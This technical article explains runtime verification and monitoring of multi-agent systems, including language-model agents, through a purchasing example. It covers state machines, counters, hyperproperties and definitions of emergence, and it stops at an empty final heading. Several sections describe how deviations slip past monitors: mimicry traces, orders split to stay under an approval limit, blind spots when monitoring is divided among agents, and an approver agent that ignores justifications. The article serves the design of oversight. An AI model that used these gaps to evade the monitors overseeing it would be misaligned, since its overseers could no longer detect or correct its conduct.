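# Detecting multi-agent behaviour that a verified state machine does not capture

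## State machines, verification and runtime monitors

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, called agents, that each do part of a job and coordinate by exchanging messages. In many recent systems, every agent runs on a large language model, a program that generates text and can operate other software. Engineers who want guarantees about such a group often design it around a finite state machine, which is a short list of the situations the system can be in and the steps that lead from one to the next. Because the list is finite, a computer can search everything the machine could do and prove, for instance, that it never sends an unapproved payment.

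A live system can still go wrong after its state machine has been verified, because the proof covers only the machine. The agents are software with bugs of their own, they work in an environment that nobody has fully described, and if they run on language models they also write to each other in free text. A monitor is a program that observes a system as it runs and reports problems. Runtime verification is the branch of computer science that builds monitors from precise specifications, and it takes most of its vocabulary from automata theory.

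### Events, runs and machines

A company might hand its purchasing to three agents. A requester asks for something, an approver approves it and a payer pays for it. The system records each request (*r*), approval (*a*) and payment (*p*) as an event.

An event is one recorded step of a system. In *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues call the set of observable events "of interest" the alphabet. Somebody has to choose which events are of interest. The purchasing alphabet is {*r*, *a*, *p*}. It has no letters for the amount, the supplier or the wording of the request, so no later analysis of the letters can recover them.

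A run is one execution of the system, written as a sequence of events. For example, "r a p r a p" is a run with two complete purchases. A language is a set of such sequences. A property is the set of acceptable sequences, and a specification is the text that defines the property.

A finite state machine consists of a finite set of states, an alphabet, a start state, a set of accepting states and a transition function, which gives the next state for a state and an event. The purchasing machine starts in idle and has this transition table:

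| State | on *r* | on *a* | on *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | requested | – | – |
| requested | – | approved | – |
| approved | – | – | idle |

A dash means that the machine has no such step. All three states are accepting, because someone may inspect the system partway through a purchase, and an incomplete purchase is not a violation. The machine's language is therefore $(rap)^*(\varepsilon \mid r \mid ra)$, which means any number of complete purchases followed by nothing, a request, or a request and its approval.

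A language is regular if some finite state machine accepts exactly the sequences in it. The machine's only memory is its current state, so a regular language can be recognised with a fixed amount of memory. Counting without a limit needs more. For example, suppose any number of approvals can accumulate before a payment goes out, and a sequence is valid if payments never outnumber approvals. No finite state machine accepts exactly the valid sequences. If a machine has *k* states, then among the inputs of 1 to *k* + 1 approvals, some two, with *i* and *j* approvals and *i* < *j*, must leave it in the same state. If *j* payments follow, the machine should accept them after *j* approvals and reject them after *i*, but it can't distinguish the two cases because it is in the same state in both. The purchasing machine avoids this problem because it never has more than one purchase open.

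### What a model checker proves

The company's engineers have proved that no payment occurs without its own approval, so one approval cannot cover two payments. Formally, every initial stretch *u* of every run must satisfy $\#_p(u) \le \#_a(u)$, where $\#_p(u)$ and $\#_a(u)$ are the numbers of payments and approvals in *u*.

Model checking can prove such a property automatically. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) describes the standard method, in which the checker turns the property into a second automaton that accepts exactly the violating runs, puts it in parallel with the model and searches for a run that both accept. The purchasing machine is small enough to check by hand, by pairing its current state with the balance of unspent approvals. The search starts at (idle, 0). A request leads to (requested, 0), an approval to (approved, 1), and a payment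 back to (idle, 0), which the search has already visited. Only these three pairs are reachable and none has a negative balance, so the property holds for runs of any length.

If we add a shortcut for cheap orders, an extra *p* arrow from requested back to idle, the search reaches a balance of −1 after two events and returns "r p" as a counterexample. Counterexamples in real designs can be much longer. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) reports one of 35 steps in the design of the DynamoDB database, in which a particular interleaving of failures and recoveries could lose data. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had missed the bug.

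The number of states an exhaustive search must check grows quickly as machines are added. Twenty copies of the purchasing machine side by side have 3<sup>20</sup> joint states, about 3.5 billion. People who write models therefore leave out details they think are unnecessary, and the proof covers only what they keep. The specifications in the Amazon paper run from about 100 to 940 lines for parts of some very large services.

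Engineers new to the method usually ask how anyone knows that the running code implements the verified design. Newcombe and colleagues reply, "The answer is that we don't." Amazon has since narrowed the gap. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai describe PObserve, a tool from 2023 that checks a running system's logs against the verified specification. PObserve checks only the logged runs, so it monitors the system but does not prove that the code implements the design.

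The gap can come from compiler bugs or from an execution environment that behaves differently from what the designers expected, as Leucker notes in an article for *ERCIM News*. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the second cause with a hypothetical cruise control. Its designers assume that a driver never brakes and accelerates at the same moment, which keeps the search small. Verification succeeds under that assumption, but the system crashes when a driver presses both pedals. In the purchasing system, a network fault might make the payer's software send the same payment twice, producing "r a p p". The proof is still valid for the state machine, but it doesn't cover this sequence because the state machine has no transition for the second payment.

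### A monitor reads one run

Runtime verification checks only the run in progress, rather than all possible runs. Leucker and Schallhart define a monitor as "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". Model checking has to establish that one language is contained in another, which for nondeterministic automata can take exponential time with every known method. A monitor only has to establish whether a single sequence belongs to a language, which takes far less computation. It also needs no model of the system's internals, so it can check a black box, provided that the box emits events.

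Bartocci and colleagues split the work into writing the specification, generating a monitor from it and connecting the monitor to the running system. For the purchasing machine the generating is almost free, since a transition table is already something a program can execute. Replace every dash with a fourth state, *flagged*, and give that state no way out. The monitor then remembers one state and does one table lookup per event, however long the run becomes. On the two runs "r a p" and "r p" it goes through these states:

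| Run | Start | After 1st event | After 2nd event | After 3rd event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r a p | idle | requested | approved | idle |
| r p | idle | requested | **flagged** | |

In the second run, the payment arrives while the machine is in *requested*. The table has no entry for *p* in that state, so the monitor flags the event. It also flags the duplicate payment in "r a p p", the fourth event.

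The state without an exit makes the table a proper monitor. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) requires a monitor to reach its verdict from a finite beginning of the run and never retract it, and notes that ordinary finite automata fail this requirement. For example, a version of the purchasing machine that accepts only in idle would give a verdict of yes at the start, no during the purchase and yes again at the end, which would be of little use in deciding whether to freeze a bank account. With the trap state, a late approval ("r p a") does not clear the flag raised when the money went out without approval.

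The absence of a flag is less conclusive than a flag. After "r a p", the monitor has found no violation, but the next event may be a stray payment. Leucker and Schallhart call this verdict "inconclusive" and treat it as a third value alongside true and false. For some properties, every finite run is inconclusive.

The choice of specification also affects what the monitor flags. A monitor built from the state machine flags every step missing from the machine's table, including a second request made before approval ("r r a p"). A monitor built only from the proved property compares payments with approvals, and it accepts this sequence because no money moved without approval. The stricter monitor catches more, but some of what it catches is harmless.

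### State machines as scaffolds for language-model agents

Much current software for language-model agents uses state machines because a model that decides what happens next may eventually skip a step or stop early. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) describes letting the model decide as "sampling a control-flow edge from a probability distribution", and proposes leaving sequencing, branching and looping to ordinary code. It also argues that the failure is structural and that more capable models will not fix it. The paper is right that a more capable model would not guarantee correct control flow, but an argument from principle cannot show how often a good model actually goes wrong.

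*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) measured something close to this by holding the task rules and the model fixed and varying only how the agent learned where it stood in the task: from the raw transcript, from a text checklist, from directives at every turn, or through a gate that refused actions the current state did not allow. Agents on two open models failed at every task size when state was supplied only as text. Reasoning at every turn fixed this only for an agent on a frontier model. Model capability therefore matters somewhat, though an enforced gate does not depend on it.

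According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), StateFlow, a 2024 system by Wu and colleagues, modelled a language model's work as a state machine and outperformed unstructured prompting on multi-step tasks. The paper adds that existing designs of this kind fix the states before the run begins and cannot change them in response to what the agent finds.

*MetaAgent* (Zhang, Liu and Xiao, 2025) uses a language model to design the state machine. Each state has an agent, an instruction for it, a list of other agents that receive its output, and a "condition verifier" that decides which state comes next. On five small software projects, MetaAgent's systems passed 85 per cent of the checks, against 35 per cent for MetaGPT, a fixed pipeline designed by people. When Zhang and colleagues removed the transitions back to earlier states, MetaAgent's score also dropped to 35 per cent. A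 believable explanation is that a tester agent that found a bug could no longer send the work back to the programmer agent. These scores are rough, since each project had only four checks.

The condition verifier is the part of MetaAgent that matters for monitoring. The transition conditions are written in natural language, and the verifier is a language model given the same standing instructions as the agent whose work it judges, plus the list of conditions. The state machine fixes which transitions are possible, but whether the system takes one depends on how the verifier interprets text written by another language model.

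Other designs require a person to approve the decisive transition. In *MarkovSim* (2026), a system for engineering simulations, the planning agent drafts its plan in the ANALYSIS state, moves to ASK_HUMAN for information or review, and reaches ACCEPT only after the engineer approves. This step matches the approval step in the purchasing machine, except that a human gives the approval.

Workflows like these are well suited to automatic checking because the frameworks that run them expose their graphs. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts workflow graphs from four such frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK) and can test whether every path to a sensitive tool passes through a human. The test removes the human nodes and checks which nodes can still be reached from the start. If the payment tool is one of them, a path bypasses the approver. Of the 18 workflows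 that Xavier and colleagues constructed for their benchmark, 55 per cent violated a human-gate policy, but they warn that this figure does not describe systems in production.

*Agentproof* does not try to prove anything about the meaning of what the models write. *Lean4Agent* (2026) similarly has a first layer that checks the workflow's structure without using the language model. Structural results hold whatever the models write, so they give no information about the text itself. Runtime monitoring alone does not close this gap either. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found that runtime monitoring was the most mature way of enforcing safety on such agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches. They also gave seven of the field's nine principal claims the lowest grade of certainty, so runtime monitoring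 may not keep that ranking.

When language models fill the three purchasing roles, the requester writes a justification, and the approver reads it and replies. The state machine ensures that an approval comes before every payment, but not that the approver considered the justification. It also doesn't reveal whether the two agents have drifted into using wording that always gets approved. The monitor receives "r a p" whether or not these problems occur, finds an entry in its table for each event and raises no flag.

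## Ways a behaviour can lie outside a verified state machine

A deviation is behaviour of the running system that the verified state machine does not describe. A payer that sends the same payment twice and an approver that no longer reads justifications both deviate from the purchasing machine. The monitor flags the duplicate payment but misses the inattentive approver, which takes different work to catch.

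A behaviour can lie outside a verified state machine in at least four ways. The system may produce a sequence of events that the machine rejects. Checking the rule the system must obey may take more memory than any finite-state machine has. A forbidden action may produce the same events as a permitted one. Or each run may be acceptable by itself, with the violation visible only when runs are compared. An engineer can respond by adding states, recording more in each event or building a different kind of monitor, but may easily waste effort on a response that cannot work.

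### Sequences the machine rejects

The machine $M$ has alphabet $\Sigma$ and language $L(M)$. A run $w$ of events from $\Sigma$ lies outside the machine in the simplest sense when $w \notin L(M)$. An example is payment before approval, "r p", which the monitor flags using its existing states and letters.

Adding states or arrows would only change which sequences count as acceptable. With the shortcut for cheap orders, "r p" becomes normal. *A Formal Framework for Program Anomaly Detection* (Shu, Yao and Ryder, 2015) calls this choice the "scope of the norm" and separates it from the power of the detector, which is software that checks another program's behaviour for signs of an attack or a bug. Two of the detectors it discusses, VPStatic and VtPath, use the same kind of automaton, but VPStatic accepts every path that the program's code permits, while VtPath accepts only paths recorded during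 training. VtPath therefore flags a legitimate path that is missing from its training data, and adding the path to that data stops the alarm.

A verified state machine covers only the transitions its engineers listed in the transition table, so a rejected sequence may point to a gap in the table rather than a fault in the system. The repeated request in "r r a p" probably points to such a gap.

If the system is at fault, the fault may have occurred before the flag was raised. Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017) provides definitions that make this precise. Developers have an intended finite state machine in mind, often without writing it down, and the program they produce emulates it on a general-purpose computer. Dullien argues that a software flaw cannot be defined without reference to what the flawless version would have done.

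A concrete state of the computer consists of everything in its memory plus the line of the program that it will execute next. Many concrete states can represent the same intended state, and some represent none. Dullien divides them as follows:

- A sane state represents a state of the intended machine.
- A transitory state lies partway along an intended transition, and the program will complete that transition whatever input arrives, before it produces any output.
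- A weird state is any other concrete state.

Suppose the purchasing software keeps track of its position with two flags in memory:

| Request open | Approval unspent | Intended state |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | idle |
| yes | no | requested |
| yes | yes | approved |
| no | yes | none |

After a payment, the program switches off "request open" and then "approval unspent". Between these two steps, it has the combination of flags in the last row. This state is transitory and harmless if nothing can interrupt the program there. But if the program can crash at that moment and restart with "approval unspent" still on, it waits for the next event in a weird state. The next request switches on "request open", and with both flags on, the payer pays without asking anyone. The run is "r a p r p".

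The monitor detects the fault at the fifth event, although the fault occurred just after the third. Between those points, the monitor was in *idle* and then *requested*, and the log showed a correct purchase followed by an ordinary request. If no further request had arrived, the monitor would never have detected the fault. A richer alphabet would shorten the delay, but more states in the monitor would not. If the program logged its two flags after every restart, the monitor could detect the bad combination immediately.

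The crash is one possible cause. Dullien lists programming mistakes (probably the most common source), hardware faults, and errors in storing or transmitting the program. The definitions come from computer security, where the main concern is an attacker who gets a program into a weird state and then chooses its inputs.

### Rules that need unbounded memory

Now suppose the company lets any number of orders be open at once, and requires that payments never exceed approvals at any point in a run. Requests play no part in this rule, so we can leave them out. The language of the rule is

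$$L = \{w \in \{a,p\}^* : \#_p(u) \le \#_a(u) \text{ for every prefix } u \text{ of } w\}.$$

The earlier argument about accumulating approvals implies that no finite state machine accepts exactly $L$. The Myhill–Nerode theorem (1957) gives the same result and the exact number of states that a capped version of the rule needs.

Two beginnings of runs, $x$ and $y$, are equivalent if, for every continuation $z$, the language contains both $xz$ and $yz$ or neither. If it contains only one of them, $z$ distinguishes $x$ from $y$. The Myhill-Nerode theorem states that a language is regular exactly when all beginnings fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and that the number of classes is then the number of states in the smallest deterministic machine for the language. The machine's state has to record only those differences between beginnings that can affect a later verdict.

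To apply it to $L$, take any two numbers $m < n$ and consider the continuation $p^n$, which is *n* payments in a row.

- After $a^n$, the continuation is allowed. The balance of unspent approvals falls from *n* to 0 and never goes below 0, so $a^n p^n \in L$.
- After $a^m$, it is not allowed. Payment number *m* + 1 has no approval, so $a^m p^n \notin L$.

Hence $p^n$ distinguishes $a^m$ from $a^n$. Since this works for every pair of numbers, the beginnings $\varepsilon, a, aa, aaa, \ldots$ all belong to different classes. There are therefore infinitely many classes, so $L$ is not regular.

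Next, suppose the company allows at most *k* unspent approvals at a time, so that the balance must always stay between 0 and *k*. For a beginning that has kept within these limits, only the balance matters to what may follow. This gives *k* + 1 classes, one for each balance from 0 to *k*, and the continuation $p^n$ still distinguishes any two of them. Beginnings that have already broken the rule form one more class, because no continuation can repair them. The smallest machine therefore has *k* + 1 counting states and a violation state. For *k* = 2 it looks like this:

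| State | on *a* | on *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | violation |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | violation | 1 |
| violation | violation | violation |

So more states do help here, provided that the purchasing software enforces the cap. If only the monitor has a cap, it flags the third approval in "a a a p p p", even though no money moves without approval. If the monitor instead stays in state 2 when a third approval arrives, it does not count that approval and later flags the third payment, which is legitimate. Every finite monitor for the uncapped rule makes some mistake, either a false alarm or a missed violation. A better fix is to have the purchasing software refuse new approvals while *k* are outstanding, which makes the capped rule the right one.

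A richer alphabet does not solve the problem. If every logged event included the current balance, the software that writes the log would have to do the counting, and that software may be what is broken.

A different kind of monitor can easily check the payments rule with one counter, an integer variable that goes up by 1 for each approval and down by 1 for each payment. The monitor flags a negative result. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022) describes the general class, counter languages, as those that a finite automaton can recognise with the help of one or more unlimited counters.

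The Chomsky hierarchy in that title ranks languages by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognise them. Shu and colleagues use it to rank program anomaly detectors on four levels, with L-1 the most powerful. Applied to purchasing, the levels look like this:

| Level | What the detector can relate | A purchasing rule it can check |
|---|---|---|
| L-4 | nothing, since it judges each event alone | every event is *r*, *a* or *p* |
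| L-3 (regular) | neighbouring events, through a finite set of states | no payment directly follows a request |
| L-2 (context-free) | nested events, through a stack | payments never exceed approvals |
| L-1 (context-sensitive) | events far apart, in any arrangement | the company pays orders in the sequence in which it approved them |

An L-4 detector is useful only when a single event is suspicious in itself, such as a program opening the system's password file. L-3 includes detectors that use a list of permitted short fragments. For the purchasing machine, a list of the pairs "ra", "ap" and "pr" is enough to reject "r p".

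L-2 matters in ordinary programs because function calls can nest to any depth, and each must return to the place that made it. A detector can check this with a stack, adding an entry at each call and removing the top one at each return. A stack of identical entries works as a counter, so the same detector can also check the payments rule.

The purchasing rule for L-1 needs more than a stack. Suppose each order is for either travel or equipment, and the monitor has to check that the payments follow the same sequence of types as the approvals. A stack returns the newest entry first, so it could check a rule of "last approved, first paid". For "first approved, first paid", the monitor needs the bottom entry, which it can't reach without discarding everything above it. A queue works and is about as easy to program, but the rule is then no longer context-free.

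Shu and colleagues warn that the levels rank a method's potential, not the performance of a particular detector. They also reported that no commercial product went beyond L-3 in 2015. Some monitors for multi-agent systems, however, use richer languages. For example, the notation in Ferrando, Ancona and Mascardi's *Decentralizing MAS Monitoring with DecAMon* (2017) can describe event sequences that are not context-free.

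Even a monitor with a counter misses some payments that have no matching approval. If the approver approves order 8 and the payer pays order 7, the count balances. The letters *a* and *p* don't include order numbers, so adding memory to the monitor would not let it detect the mismatch.

### Distinctions the alphabet erases

An observation function *h* maps everything that happened in a run to the sequence of letters the monitor receives. The alphabet erases a relevant distinction when the specification permits one full history *x* and forbids another, *y*, but $h(x) = h(y)$.

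Suppose every order above €1,000 needs a manager's signature. A requester who wants equipment for €2,400 splits it into three orders of €800, and the ordinary approver approves each one. The monitor receives "r a p r a p r a p". Three unrelated purchases of €800 produce the same letters. A monitor that reads only these letters has to flag both histories or neither, whether it has three states or unlimited memory.

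Even if the log records the amounts, the amounts alone show three orders below the limit. The monitor also needs the supplier, the date and a rule that uses them. For example, the company might require a manager's signature whenever orders to one supplier exceed €1,000 in a calendar week. A finite machine can keep the weekly totals if the list of suppliers is fixed and amounts are in whole euros. But it would also flag a buyer who really needed three separate things from one supplier, because the log still doesn't record why the buyer placed the orders.

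Shu and colleagues offer a way to measure how much a log leaves out. Their "precise trace" is the full sequence of instructions a program executes, and a "practical trace" is the part a detector receives. A detector's precision is the average number of precise traces that share one practical trace, so a smaller number is better.

If a purchase can be for any of 1,000 amounts and from any of 50 suppliers, 50,000 different purchases all appear as "r a p", and $50{,}000^3$, or 125 trillion, different histories appear as three purchases in a row. Recording the amount reduces these figures to 50 and 125,000.

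Shu and colleagues' first theorem is that the expressive power of a detector's language determines its detection capability. This seems to me stronger than their proof supports. The proof compares a detector that records two executions differently with one that records them identically. It shows that a detector can't distinguish executions that it records identically, but not that a stack is better than a finite set of states when both work from the same record. In a footnote, they say that an L-2 detector that ignores the arguments of calls could catch fewer attacks than an L-3 detector that analyses them. It is better to treat memory and alphabet as separate scales.

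Attackers deliberately exploit distinctions that the trace leaves out. In a mimicry attack, a harmful execution is built to leave the same practical trace as a normal one. Shu and colleagues consider such attacks inevitable, because nobody can efficiently build a detector that rules them all out. Splitting an order is a mimicry attack that takes no technical skill. Recording more of a program's internal activity limits such attacks, but it can more than double the running time, and industry usually tolerates a slowdown of at most 5 per cent. Adding an amount and a supplier to a purchase event slows the system far less.

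Dividing the monitoring of a multi-agent system among several monitors can also hide violations. The DecAMon paper gives an example with four agents. The rule is that either Alice asks Dave for a meeting or Carol asks Bob for one, but not both. If each agent has its own monitor and both requests are sent, each monitor accepts the message its agent sent or received, so none flags the violation. A single monitor covering both Alice and Carol catches it. The DecAMon algorithm works out which agents must share a monitor so that the monitors together detect exactly what a central one would.

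Similarly, a purchasing monitor that receives only the payer's events gets "p" from both the run "r p" and the run "r a p". It therefore cannot detect payment before approval, which is easy to catch with the full alphabet.

### Relations between runs

Suppose the company also requires that approval not depend on who asks. So that the monitor has the relevant information, the log now records the requester and contents of each request, and a new event *d* marks a declined request. Each order is a separate run. If Ann and Ben each ask for the same chair, there are four possible runs: Ann's request is approved, Ann's is declined, Ben's is approved, or Ben's is declined.

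A system that approves both requests obeys the rule, and so does one that declines both, so a check of individual runs must accept all four. But that check would then also pass a system that approves Ann and declines Ben, which the rule forbids. Therefore, no set of acceptable runs can express the rule.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, provide the missing concept. A trace property *P* is a set of runs, and a system satisfies it if all the system's runs are in the set. A hyperproperty **H** is a set of sets of runs. If *T* is the set of all runs that a system can produce, the two conditions are

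$$T \models P \iff T \subseteq P, \qquad T \models \mathbf{H} \iff T \in \mathbf{H}.$$

A hyperproperty thus lists acceptable systems, where a trace property lists acceptable runs. Writing $\text{req}(t)$ for the contents of the request in run *t*, without the requester's name, and $\text{dec}(t)$ for the decision, the approval rule becomes

$$\mathbf{H} = \{T : \text{for all } t, t' \in T,\ \text{req}(t) = \text{req}(t') \Rightarrow \text{dec}(t) = \text{dec}(t')\}.$$

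This follows the pattern of observational determinism, a security policy that requires runs to keep looking alike to a user without clearance if they looked alike to that user at the start. In *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner (2025) also classifies requirements about knowledge and robustness as hyperproperties.

This classification depends on where a run begins and ends. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a limit on mean response time is a trace property if it applies within each execution, and a hyperproperty if it applies to the mean over all executions. Likewise, if the company treats a whole year's log as one run, a monitor can look for identical requests that received different decisions. It would still miss a biased decision on a request that nobody else made.

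The usual proofs do not cover rules of this kind. Engineers normally write properties for a model checker in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) points out that the standard temporal logics can refer to only one path at a time, and introduces versions that can compare several.

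Even a hyperproperty proved for the machine may not hold for the system. For example, a weaker version of the approval rule requires only that any decision possible for one requester is also possible for another. A machine with arrows for both *a* and *d* after every request satisfies it. If the running system always approves Ann and always declines Ben, it breaks the rule, but a monitor built from the machine flags nothing because each of the system's runs is also a run of the machine. This cannot happen with trace properties, because if all the machine's runs are acceptable, so is any selection from them. Clarkson and Schneider make the same point with a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs don't depend on the secret, but an implementation that always picks the third option reveals it.

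A machine that satisfies the stricter rule, under which identical requests must get identical decisions, still satisfies it after runs are removed. But the machine with both arrows violates the rule before any runs are removed, so there would be no proof to carry over.

The monitor must read runs together, because more states do not help a monitor that reads one run at a time. It also needs the richer alphabet, since without names and contents there is nothing to compare. For the strict rule, two runs are enough to show a violation. Clarkson and Schneider prove that if every violation of a rule shows up in at most *k* runs and no later event can repair it, the rule reduces to an ordinary safety property of *k* copies of the system running side by side. In purchasing, the company could send each request to two copies of the approver, once under Ann's name and once under Ben's. A simple finite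 monitor could then read the decisions in pairs and flag (*a*, *d*) and (*d*, *a*).

The weaker rule is harder to monitor because it requires that for every run another one exists. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) shows that for many rules of this form, no monitor can reach a verdict from observed runs alone.

Language-model agents complicate the paired test. A model that samples its output may approve a request once and decline it the next time, even when the same person asks. Under the strict rule, this is a violation, even though the requester's name did not affect the decision. A rule about approval rates over many runs would suit such an approver better, and it has the same form as the limit on mean response time over all executions.

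The inattentive approver is another example, because its decision should depend on the justification but does not. A single approval of a well-justified order does not show whether the approver is inattentive, but if it still approves the order after someone replaces the justification with nonsense, it is ignoring the justification.

### The objection that every computer is finite

A real computer has a fixed amount of memory, so it has finitely many states, and every set of event sequences it can recognise or produce is regular. This might suggest that a large enough state machine captures everything, and that rules beyond the regular level matter only in theory. Dullien accepts that a finite state machine can model any real software with finite input, given enough states.

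The premise is true, but the machine it implies is not the three-state purchasing machine that the engineers verified. Knowing that some gigantic machine describes the whole system does not give anyone a transition table to check or to run as a monitor. Dullien's toy example is a server that stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs, where each password and each secret is a nonzero 32-bit number. Its intended machine needs a separate state for every possible set of stored pairs, and the number of such sets has about 80,000 digits.

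The payments rule is a smaller example of this. A 64-bit counter has $2^{64}$ values (about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$). A transition table covering all of them would be far too large to store, but a program needs only eight bytes of memory and a comparison with zero. The unbounded description is useful because it is short and a proof about it holds at every size, including the size the hardware allows.

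The ranking by Shu and colleagues also has to be read as a ranking of the descriptions that engineers can write and use. They place a running program at L-1 because it is a Turing machine with limited resources. But the abstract machine they use to represent it has a finite stack and finite registers, so strictly speaking it is a very large finite automaton and belongs at L-3. Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Just Automata?*, apply the hierarchy to AI agents and treat an agent's memory architecture as what determines its computational power. The same qualification applies, since a real agent's memory is finite.

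In any case, the objection concerns only rules that need unbounded memory. The split order involves nine events, and the comparison between Ann and Ben involves two short runs. A monitor that could store all of these events would still miss the split order without the amounts and suppliers, and it could not compare Ann and Ben if it judged each run alone.

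## When the behaviour of several agents counts as emergent

One faulty program is enough to cause a double payment, but some failures take at least two agents. For example, two purchasing agents might each lock a file that the other one needs and then wait forever, although either of them would finish if it ran alone. People often call such behaviour emergent, but they mean different things by it. Luong (2014), in *Grammar-Based Set-Theoretic Formalization of Emergence in Complex Systems*, sorts the definitions into four schools:

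- Emergence is any unexpected property of the whole that none of the parts has.
- It is unexpected and also harmful.
- It is something that nobody could predict by analysing anything simpler than the whole system.
- It comes from the interactions of the parts, but nobody can derive it from the individual parts.

Surprise is a poor criterion for a monitor because it depends on the observer. The second deadlock surprises nobody, but it blocks purchasing as thoroughly as the first. A program needs a definition that specifies what to compare. Such definitions usually combine the agents' separate descriptions in a stated way and count as emergent anything the group does beyond that combination. What counts as emergent therefore depends heavily on how the descriptions are combined.

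### Subtracting the parts from the whole

In 2003, Kubik proposed running the agents together, running each one alone, and subtracting the second result from the first. Szabo and Teo (2015), in *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, build on his formula:

$$L_\xi = L_{\text{whole}} - L_{\text{sum}}$$

Each element of these sets is a state of the system. $L_{\text{whole}}$ contains the states that the agents reach when they interact. $L_{\text{sum}}$ contains the states obtained by running each agent alone and overlaying their separate states in every combination. The emergent states, $L_\xi$, are those in $L_{\text{whole}}$ but not in $L_{\text{sum}}$.

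The purchasing system is small enough to work through. Suppose the requester is either idle or has asked, the approver is idle or has approved, and the payer is idle or has paid. A requester alone can still ask for something. An approver or payer alone has an empty inbox and stays idle. This gives

- $L_{\text{sum}}$ = {(idle, idle, idle), (asked, idle, idle)}
- $L_{\text{whole}}$ = the same two states, plus (asked, approved, idle) and (asked, approved, paid)
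- $L_\xi$ = {(asked, approved, idle), (asked, approved, paid)}.

Both emergent states occur in an ordinary purchase, so a monitor that flagged them would flag every order the company places and still miss the inattentive approver.

Szabo and Teo avoid part of this problem by treating $L_\xi$ only as a set of candidates, from which someone still has to pick the emergent property. They also narrow both sets in the subtraction, giving $L_\xi = L^I_{\text{whole}} - L^P_{\text{sum}}$. The *I* restricts the first set to states that result from rules of interest to the modeller, and the *P* restricts the second to combinations that are possible in practice. However, they leave calculating $L^P_{\text{sum}}$ to future work and subtract the full $L_{\text{sum}}$ in their experiments.

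The test case is Boids, a 1987 simulation in which birds avoid crowding their neighbours, match their neighbours' heading and move towards their neighbours' average position. A group of five ducks and five geese on an 8 × 8 grid went through 26 distinct states. Overlaying the flights of birds flying alone gave 13,314,066 combinations, but these included only 3 of the 26 states, so the other 23 were emergent. With four birds, 6 of 13 states were emergent.

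A lone bird in this model never changes its velocity, so almost any swerve produces an emergent state, even if the bird is only avoiding a collision. The subtraction finds these states without prior knowledge of the emergent property, but identifying flocking among them requires such knowledge. Szabo and Teo had to define flocking as at least five birds of one type flying together, each with an immediate neighbour of its own type. In the run they illustrate, 10 of the 11 emergent states met this definition.

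The ten-bird calculation took about an hour, mostly because of the millions of combinations in $L_{\text{sum}}$. A simpler test for larger flocks omitted the subtraction and counted a state as emergent if interaction with neighbours had changed the system by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This made it possible to simulate 1,024 birds on a 128 × 128 grid in about nine hours. But 4,060 of the 4,072 states then counted as emergent, so an alarm based on this test would go off in almost every state.

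### Combining languages

A more generous way of combining the parts makes fewer things emergent. Freund, Kelemen and Păun (2003), in *A Note on Emergence in Multi-Agent String Processing Systems*, start from the language of each agent and allow any number of standard operations on these languages. The operations include taking the union of two languages, joining their sequences end to end, repeating sequences, intersecting with a regular language, and replacing letters by other letters or sequences. The set of all languages obtainable in this way is called an AFL, for abstract family of languages. A system $\Sigma$ with agents $\sigma_1, \ldots, \sigma_n$ displays AFL emergence if

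$$L(\Sigma) \notin \mathrm{AFL}(\{L(\sigma_1), \ldots, L(\sigma_n)\}).$$

Allowing fewer operations gives weaker grades of emergence.

In their example, two agents rewrite a shared string. The first can replace *A* with *aB*. The second can replace *B* with either *Ab* or *b*. Alone, the first agent can produce only "aB", and the second only "Ab" and "b". If they share a string that starts as *A*, however, they can take turns:

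$$A \Rightarrow aB \Rightarrow aAb \Rightarrow aaBb \Rightarrow aabb$$

The first agent adds an *a* on the left and the second adds a *b* on the right, so together they produce the language $\{a^n b^n : n \ge 1\}$. If *a* is an approval and *b* a payment, this is one or more approvals followed by the same number of payments. No finite state machine accepts exactly this language, for the same reason that none can check the uncapped payments rule. The agents' separate languages are finite, and the permitted operations turn finite languages only into regular ones, so the group's language, which is not regular, is emergent.

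The result depends on how the agents cooperate. If the second agent added its *b* on the same side as the first agent's *a*, by replacing *B* with *bA* or *b*, the group would produce repetitions of "ab", which form a regular language. But Freund and colleagues report that agents with regular grammars can generate languages that are not context-free if each keeps its own string and sends it to the others on request.

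If all the agents have regular languages, no regular behaviour counts as emergent under this definition, however unexpected. This excludes both flocking on a finite grid and payment before approval. A monitor also could not detect AFL emergence in such a group from its log, because any finite collection of runs is a regular language. AFL emergence therefore describes what a design makes possible rather than anything a monitor can find in recorded runs.

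### Emergence as a need to simulate

As Szabo and Teo summarise Bedau's 1997 definition, a property of the whole is weakly emergent if it follows from the rules of the parts but can be derived only by simulation. One of Bedau's examples comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their eight neighbours are alive. The "R pentomino", a pattern of five live cells, settles down after 1,103 steps, inside a region of 51 by 109 cells, and the way to find this out is to simulate it.

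A weakly emergent behaviour can surprise the engineers, but it can't deviate from a complete model, because by definition it follows from the model's rules. The log also doesn't show whether a behaviour is weakly emergent, since a flock produces the same events whether someone predicted it with a short calculation or needed a week of simulation. Weak emergence is a good reason to simulate a system before deploying it, but a monitor can't test for it.

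### Emergence as a broken specification

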